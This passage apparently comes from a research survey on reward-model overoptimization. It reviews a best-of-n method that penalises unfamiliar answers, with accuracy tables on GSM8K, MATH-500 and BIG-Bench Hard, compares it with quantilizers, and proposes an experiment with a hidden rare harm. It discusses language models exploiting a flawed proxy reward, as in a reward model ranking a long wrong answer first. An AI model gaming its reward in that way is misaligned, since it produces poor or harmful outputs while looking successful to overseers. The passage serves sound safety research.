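In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) keep best-of-n but subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each answer's score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, and the size of its error is the penalty. Unlike a penalty for disagreement within an ensemble, this one can lower the score of an unusual answer that every reward model in the ensemble would overrate.

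The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model. The penalty network was trained on answers to GSM8K questions and tested on GSM8K and two other benchmarks. Each cell below gives the accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

| Questions | Reward only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% / 71.5% | 82.6% / 81.1% | 81.3% / 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% / 8.5% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 13.6% / 11.9% |
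| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% / 1.7% | 18.5% / 11.0% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

The penalty improved accuracy at n = 512 in all three tests. Yu and colleagues report a gain of 15.5% on GSM8K, but that figure compares the best accuracy with the penalty to the accuracy without it at n = 512. When n = 512 for both, the gain is 9.6 percentage points, or about 13%. They also write that accuracy keeps rising with n, although their table shows it falling 1.5 points from its peak.

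The most surprising results are in the last column, for the penalty alone. On the two harder benchmarks, the best rule ignored the reward score and picked the most familiar-looking of the 512 answers. This rule also beat plain imitation in every test. Plain imitation draws a single answer, which is best-of-n with n = 1, so its accuracy can't exceed the peak for reward only, and the penalty alone beat that peak even at n = 512. Much of the benefit on those two benchmarks therefore came from giving less weight to a poor proxy, rather than from combining it with a good measure of its uncertainty.

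The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer to a question about laundry first out of 1,000. Adding the penalty moved it to 996th, probably because its final answer was not in the required format. The penalty also moved a short, correct answer to another question from 976th to first. It worked here because good answers in the training data looked alike, so it would also lower the score of an excellent answer in an unfamiliar style.

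The design of the penalty also affected the results. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. A larger network predicted the features more accurately but made a slightly worse penalty, because it had also learned to predict the features of unusual answers.

The agent still chooses from n random draws, so the best-of-n cap holds regardless of the penalty. At n = 512, the expected hidden cost is at most 512 times the base cost. In this respect the method is close to quantilizing a pessimistic score, except that it always takes the top-ranked draw. Yu and colleagues consider Huang and colleagues' method too conservative, but their main results include no direct comparison of the two.

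### The missing comparison

None of these experiments tested a quantilizer and a risk-averse policy on the same task. Carey compared quantilizers with imitators and maximisers, Banerjee and colleagues compared two fine-tuning methods, and the best-of-n studies compared ways of selecting answers. The experiments used different tasks, proxies and measures of success, so their results can't be combined into a direct comparison, though one may exist elsewhere.

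The question-answering tests are also poorly suited to such a comparison. Their worst outcome is a wrong answer, so no action can resemble class E, which is rare and extremely harmful. If a method caused a disaster in one answer out of 1,000, accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, while the smallest error range in Huang and colleagues' table is almost 0.9.

A more informative experiment would plant a rare harm in the base distribution, leave it out of the proxy and record the total cost instead of the accuracy. The experimenters would know k exactly, so they could compare the quantilizer's hidden cost with k/q. With a harm as rare as class E, they would need about 300 draws from a 0.1-quantilizer to be fairly sure of seeing it at least once. They could test the risk-averse policy twice, once with a few reward models that penalise the harm and once with none that do.
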